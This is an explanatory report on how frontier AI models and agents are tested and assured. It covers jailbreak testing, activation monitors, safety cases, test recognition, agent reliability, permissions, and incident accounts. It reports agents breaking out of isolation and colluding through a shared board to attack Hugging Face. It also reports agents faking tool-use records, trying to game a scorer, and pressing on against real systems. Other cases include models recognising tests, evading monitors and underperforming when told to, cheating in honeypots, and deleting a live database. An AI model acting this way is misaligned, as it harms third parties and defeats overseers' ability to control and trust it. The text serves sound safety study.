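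Failures may also reflect poor testing. Elicitation means trying to bring out everything a model can do, using better prompts and tools, more attempts or extra training. Changing the harness alone can greatly change a score, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Refusals can hide ability too, so Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, to test how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign.

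A negative result after thorough elicitation supports the claim that these testers couldn't get the model to do the task with the tools and time they had. That is a much stronger claim than a failure on a standard benchmark would support, but it weakens as other people find better methods. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team can elicit everything that internet users will after release, so developers should set their thresholds with a margin.

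### Attacking the safeguards

If a model has a dangerous ability, testers next check whether users can reach it. These testers, often called red-teamers, look for "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's refusals and filters.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% still got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a wording that works once may keep working. OpenAI also has other layers of protection, including classifiers that look for misuse and stricter limits for high-risk accounts. Estimating how often an attack would succeed therefore requires testing all the layers together, since one wording might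 get past several of them.

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. This result depends on how thorough the search was as well as how robust the model is, and it would be more convincing if the same testers had recently found such jailbreaks in comparable systems. As a further precaution, Anthropic temporarily set its filters to block more than necessary, including some legitimate requests. OpenAI also retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which shows that it has fixed those jailbreaks but not that there are no new ones.

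All this evidence concerns the service the developer runs. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers and train it not to refuse. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, can weaken a model's protections by accident.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can also examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses classifiers to inspect activations at every token a model produces. The classifiers flag possible problems for automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to bypass safeguards. The whole monitoring system increases the computing needed for the work it covers by an estimated 20%.

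This method has the advantage of not depending on what the model writes about itself. But a classifier recognises patterns like those in its training examples, so the absence of an alarm shows only that it found no such pattern. Its miss rate is unknown for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has produced on purpose, much as the truck monitor's is for unfamiliar images. For now, inspection is more useful for catching problems than for showing that a model has none.

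### "Cannot rule out" and "no indication"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. The company had preliminary results and expert opinions but no proof, yet it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network access, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

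OpenAI then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

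The conclusion involves some extrapolation, because a browser and an operating system aren't obviously "many" systems. But the extrapolation led to more protection. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent 25 days developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

Anthropic's findings for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, mostly go the other way. On cybersecurity, it saw "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. "No indication" and "cannot rule out" can both be true of the same model, especially if the tests are weak, but missing evidence triggers precautions under a "cannot rule out" standard and leaves the model below the threshold under a "no indication" standard. The companies judged different models against different thresholds, so this difference doesn't show that one was more careful overall.

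Anthropic's argument about novel weapons is stronger than a bare "no indication" because it cites observed weaknesses, which are a reason to doubt the ability. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from its earlier model Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model out of CB-2. The argument still depends on whether skilled people could make up for those weaknesses, and on how much improvement can accumulate across successive models before someone decides it is too much.

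In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz raises this last problem about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had expert teams work with the model on a biological task, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks what score would have put it above.

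The threshold has also moved. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic changed the test from whether a model significantly helps an attacker to whether it can substitute for scarce experts, which is harder to meet. Saving an expert team more than a week might count as significant help, but it doesn't replace the team.

Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), one of the external testers, had 10 business days of access to Opus 5.5 and said that its work wasn't meant to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. That estimate doesn't rule out a doubling, but it concerned a later internal model, so it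 doesn't refute the finding for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its strongest publicly available models, even though its findings were negative.

### Arguments in a frontier safety case

A safety case for one of these models uses the same structure of claims, evidence and argument as the truck's. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate about such cases nascent, but most of the arguments fall into three kinds:

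- *The model is incapable.* It couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it. This rests on capability tests and elicitation, and requires few assumptions about users or about how the model tends to behave. It stops working as models improve, as it did for cybersecurity with Astra.
- *The safeguards hold.* The model could cause the harm, but refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access prevent it. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra have to cover both criminals who use the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself.
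- *The model can be trusted.* It could cause the harm, and might even get past the safeguards, but it won't try. This rests on how the developer trained the model and on how it behaves when it has an opportunity to misbehave.

For the last of these, OpenAI used "honeypot" tests, which gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Such tests can also produce results unfavorable to the developer. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes reporting that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less honest about its actions and more often went ahead without permission. OpenAI cancelled its release.

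Real cases combine these arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if such misalignment exists. This resembles the truck's camera and laser stop, except that likelihoods expressed in words can't be multiplied. If one reader takes "somewhat unlikely" to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 30%, they will put the chance of two such independent failures at 1% and 9%. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but a model is hardly an independent reviewer of an argument about its own family.

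### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Checks before release come too late to prevent harm that a model causes during training. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

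The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documentation would cover:

- *Alignment training.* Developers check training tasks for loopholes and avoid rewarding models that exploit them. They also track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which training must stop.
- *Containment.* Developers isolate the training systems and use partly trained models to search for ways out.
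- *Monitoring.* A live monitor alerts a person on call and can automatically pause a run. Developers also keep records that nobody can alter afterwards.

These are good practices, but a list of practices isn't an argument that the risk is low enough. The stopping levels could help make that argument if developers set them before seeing the results. The proposal also doesn't cover internal or public deployment.

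By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, and more on alignment as the model gains access to the outside world. The safety case therefore has to change between stages, even if the weights stay the same.

### Models that recognise tests

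A test predicts how a system will behave in service only if the system behaves the same way when it is tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Programmers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

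Developers can check a model's written reasoning for remarks that a situation seems to be a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model made fewer such remarks than its predecessor but could often distinguish tests from real use. A drop in these remarks may therefore mean only that the model mentions tests less often, not that it recognises fewer of them.

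Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of misbehaviour. But if the model recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 600 are evidence about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 1 in 200. The developer usually can't tell which 600 they are. If the model recognises every test, running more of them adds no evidence about ordinary use.

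More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of its coding agent, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also try to suppress the internal activity that accompanies test recognition and see whether the model then behaves worse. Finding no worse behaviour is reassuring only if they suppressed the right activity.

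Experts disagree about how much the tests still show. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who says developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies loss of control over AI, also doubts that test results carry over well to new settings. But he sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of long-term goals beyond their current task.

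Some failures appear only when a model is in use, whether or not it recognises when it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, found during limited internal use of a long-running model. The company paused access to the model and built new tests based on these failures.

A model's written reasoning has been one of the best ways to check what it is doing, but this check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking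 text.

These results mostly show that Astra can evade monitors when told to, not that it tends to do so. They still weaken all three arguments, just as dust alone can defeat several seemingly separate protections in the warehouse. Undetected underperformance undermines a claim that a model is incapable, evasion undermines the safeguards, and uninformative reasoning makes it harder to tell whether good behaviour is genuine.

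OpenAI has since proposed making this a condition for further progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each capability limit in a series. The criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This avoids having to choose a separate test for each harm, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

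### Assuring the application instead

Many of these difficulties disappear if engineers assure a particular application rather than the model behind it, because the task, the domain and the hazards are then clear again. For example, the warehouse owner could use the language model only to propose routes for the trucks, and have a conventional software guard reject any route that enters a closed aisle.

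Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people should trust an AI system for keeping to known rules, as they trust a postal service, and not as they trust a friend. The rules work like a contract, which is easier to write for a focused system than for a general-purpose model. Claude's "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses in training, is one attempt at a general contract, but Bloomfield and Rushby would want an assured external guard to enforce it.

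Some applications have no easy check. If the staff ask how high they can stack a new kind of pallet, no simple program can determine whether the answer is right. A supervisor could review the answers, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend to either ignore it or trust it completely.

The main objection is that severe misuse isn't confined to one application. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try a coding assistant, a homework tutor and the warehouse's chatbot, and use whichever has the weakest protection. The attacker could also split the work between them so that each request looks harmless. The warehouse owner lacks the expertise to test for this and can't see what happens in the other products, and most of the victims would be strangers to the owner. Some dangers also arise during training, before any application exists.

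Developers are therefore in the best position to assess severe misuse, while the owner has to assess the hazards in the warehouse. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 does not show whether its advice on pallets is sound. If the owner fine-tunes the model on warehouse records, the evidence on both misuse and warehouse hazards needs checking again.

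## Agents that act through tools

Suppose the warehouse owner puts an agent in charge of the truck fleet. It reads orders, books repairs and edits the map that tells the trucks which aisles are closed. If a chatbot wrongly says that aisle 7 is clear, a supervisor can still check before sending trucks in, but an agent that makes the same mistake marks the aisle open on the map, and the trucks drive in.

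Engineers have to assure the model, tools, permissions, memory and environment together. Permissions determine whether an agent can only display a mistake or can also act on it, for example by changing a map. A false note saved to memory on Monday can still be there on Friday. The environment includes everything the agent reads, such as an out-of-date stock list or a misleading email.

An agent's software and instructions can matter more than its model. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models would attack systems outside their task. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a preliminary finding that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when a model runs with the software and instructions of a commercial product instead of those for research tests. A test result therefore applies to the configuration tested, and it may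 no longer hold if the owner connects the agent to a new tool.

### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to be about 99.99% reliable per step.

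Real agents depart from this formula because they can recover from errors. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step and it completes about 90% of the tasks. But it can't repair everything. For example, it can correct a wrong entry in the map only before a truck reaches the aisle.

Errors also tend to cluster. An average error rate of 1% per step could mean that every step goes wrong in one task out of 100 and the other 99 tasks succeed. The rate can also rise during a task. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings for ways around the rules. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other before and during the attack.

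Testing individual steps helps find faults, but engineers also need to test complete tasks of realistic length. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a consultant described dividing a customer's plan for a one-button underwater vehicle into 250 testable parts. If each part worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all 250 would work together only about 78% of the time.

### Success on every attempt

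An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, partly because of the sources of randomness that affect any language model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many studies report only average success, too often from a single run. Repeated runs also allow testers to estimate how often an agent would succeed on every attempt. If it succeeds on *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimated chance that *k* attempts all succeed is

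C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds on 6 of 8 attempts has an estimated 54% chance of succeeding twice in a row and a 21% chance of succeeding four times. Testers then average these results over all tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking agents, points out that this estimate assumes independent attempts under the same conditions. An agent that remembers its earlier attempts violates the assumption.

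Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and the test software reset the databases before every attempt. A simulated customer made the request and revealed some facts only if the agent asked for them. The agent passed only if it left the databases in the right state, with no missing or extra changes. A few tasks also had requirements for the agent's final message.

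Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, at 66.5%, but its estimated rate of succeeding on all 20 attempts was 47.5%. If every attempt had had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, the all-20 rate would have been about 0.03%, so the agent must be very reliable on some tasks and much worse on others. A company could use this information to give it only the tasks it handles well. Kimi-K3's success rate fell further, from 57.4% on average to 17.6% for all 20 attempts.

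Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database, so a company couldn't rely on error messages to find these failures. The simulated customers were cooperative, and real ones might make the tasks harder. Twenty attempts are also too few to rule out occasional failures on a task.

Models with similar averages can differ greatly in consistency, as these results from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) show:

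| Model | Average success | Success on all eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has a much lower average than GPT-6 Astra but a higher rate of succeeding every time. For dangerous capabilities, testers care more about whether an agent succeeds at least once.

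Consistency alone isn't reassuring. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency measure that gives full marks to an agent that fails every time. The paper uses it alongside 11 other measures, including how well the agent copes when its tools fail and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, it finds that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The overall score excludes harm because an average could hide the rare failures of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

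### Scope, permissions and records

Before testing an agent, engineers need to state what it may do. The fleet agent's authorised scope might include these requirements:

- It may close any aisle at any time.
- It may reopen an aisle only after a supervisor confirms that nobody is working there.
- It may not change speed limits, safety settings or its own permissions.
- If it can't finish a task within these limits, it must stop and report the problem.

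Testers should include impossible tasks to check the last requirement. They can run the agent on a copy of the stock system with simulated trucks, make some tools fail, and compare the final map with what the agent was allowed to change. Before starting, they should confirm for themselves that the copy is not connected to the real trucks.

A written scope doesn't prevent an agent from violating it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the instruction would have mattered much less. The fleet agent should have its own account, with an expiry date and only the permissions its current task needs. If several agents share an account, investigators may be unable to tell which one acted.

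Tighter permissions also make an agent less useful. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* suggests matching an agent's authority to the organisation's ability to contain and trace its actions, because too much authority is dangerous and too little creates needless friction. This hypothesis comes from 18 interviews and still needs testing.

The action record should include every request to a tool, the tool's reply, the resulting change, and the versions of the model and instructions. Separate software should write the record to a place the agent can't alter. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute, because an agent that misunderstood the task will probably describe it wrongly too.

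### Proof for the software around the model

Engineers can prove that the software that carries out the fleet agent's proposed changes to the map follows certain rules, even though nobody can prove that the agent will always propose the right change.

Suppose each aisle is closed, confirmed clear or open, and a small program called a gate handles every change between these states. Only a supervisor can move an aisle from closed to confirmed, and the agent can then move it from confirmed to open. Closing an aisle cancels any earlier confirmation. The gate refuses all other changes. If every aisle starts closed, a verifier can check these few transitions and prove by induction that an aisle never opens unless a supervisor has confirmed it clear since it last closed. This holds for any sequence of requests, so the proof doesn't depend on the model, just as the shield's proof didn't depend on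 the truck's speed controller.

The proof assumes that every change goes through the gate. If the agent can also edit the database directly, or get a maintenance program to do it, the proof's guarantee no longer holds. The proof also can't show that the supervisor looked down the aisle.

A gate can check finished work as well as actions. Tan had an AI system write a program that generated the shape of part of an aircraft wing, and accepted it only after it passed 23 fixed checks. Later calculations gave favourable stress values, but the workflow referred some of them to an engineer instead of passing them, because there wasn't enough evidence that they were accurate. The fleet agent's gate could similarly refer a request to a supervisor when the sensors in an aisle disagree.

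### The breach of Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym, then launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, and to attack a test program through one specified flaw. But agents left each other messages in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

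METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to METR, the scorer made no such check.

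The main failed assumption was that the test environment would isolate the agents from each other and from the outside world. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so safety depended heavily on this isolation. The test designers also unknowingly gave some agents impossible tasks. The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, but some agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway.

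OpenAI could have intervened earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the shared service to communicate, but on-call staff advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs of this kind. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The company says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the June alert shows that staff also need a rule for when to stop a test.

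Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with the stored messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. By matching messages to transcripts, the investigators reconstructed the order of events, how the agents divided the work, and why they joined. They estimate that their records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the period they examined.

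In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully faked the record of some tool use. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are describing different records.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved, to analyse them. METR reports that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. Relying on it seriously weakened the independence of the analysis, although METR says the work would otherwise have been infeasible in the time available.

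METR's agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's fixes would work. METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this could take weeks or months. In its own investigation, METR couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had sensibly blocked access to it, so METR couldn't test how often that model would repeat the behaviour.

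### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The runs varied too much in task and environment for six in 141,006 to be a useful failure rate.

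In this case, the models were never isolated. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Neither company had checked properly. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the secret they had to find. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

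The false description explains only part of what happened. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system, but kept attacking. A newer internal model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

The transcripts let Anthropic identify all three incidents within a day of starting its review. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic says that live monitoring and a check of every possible internet connection before testing would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

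### Many agents together

Agents that behave well separately can cause harm together. Suppose the fleet agent sends trucks through the aisles with the fewest people, while a second agent sends staff to the aisles with the fewest trucks. Both read the same traffic figures, which refresh every ten minutes. At noon aisle 4 is empty, so both choose it. Each agent would pass its own tests, but together they could cause more than the 100 path conflicts per truck per year that the truck's safety case assumes.

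Running many agents also makes rare behaviour likely. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised message board and the owner runs 20,000 of them, the chance that at least one starts a board is about 86%. Other agents may then join a board they would never have started. At OpenAI, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the main board's first message. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

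OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this led them to work together through improvised channels too. Agents built on the same model are also likely to share errors, so one agent may readily accept another's bad idea. Testing a single agent reveals little of this behavior. In NPR's report on AI evaluation, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that each step from model to system to multiple agents adds sources of variation.

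Engineers can test the whole group of agents with its real shared services, and plant a false message to see how far it spreads. They should look for communication through any shared resource, including resources not meant for messages. They also need a way to stop every agent at once, which OpenAI is building for its evaluations.

Proofs are also harder for a group of agents than for one. When any number of agents can join a running system, no algorithm can answer every question about how they will behave. Rules on the shared resource avoid much of this difficulty, because the map's gate keeps an unconfirmed aisle closed however many agents ask to open it.

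If 1,200 agents exchange messages during a test, their results aren't 1,200 independent observations. For questions about the group's behaviour, the whole test is one observation, so engineers would have to reset everything and repeat it many times to learn how often the group fails.
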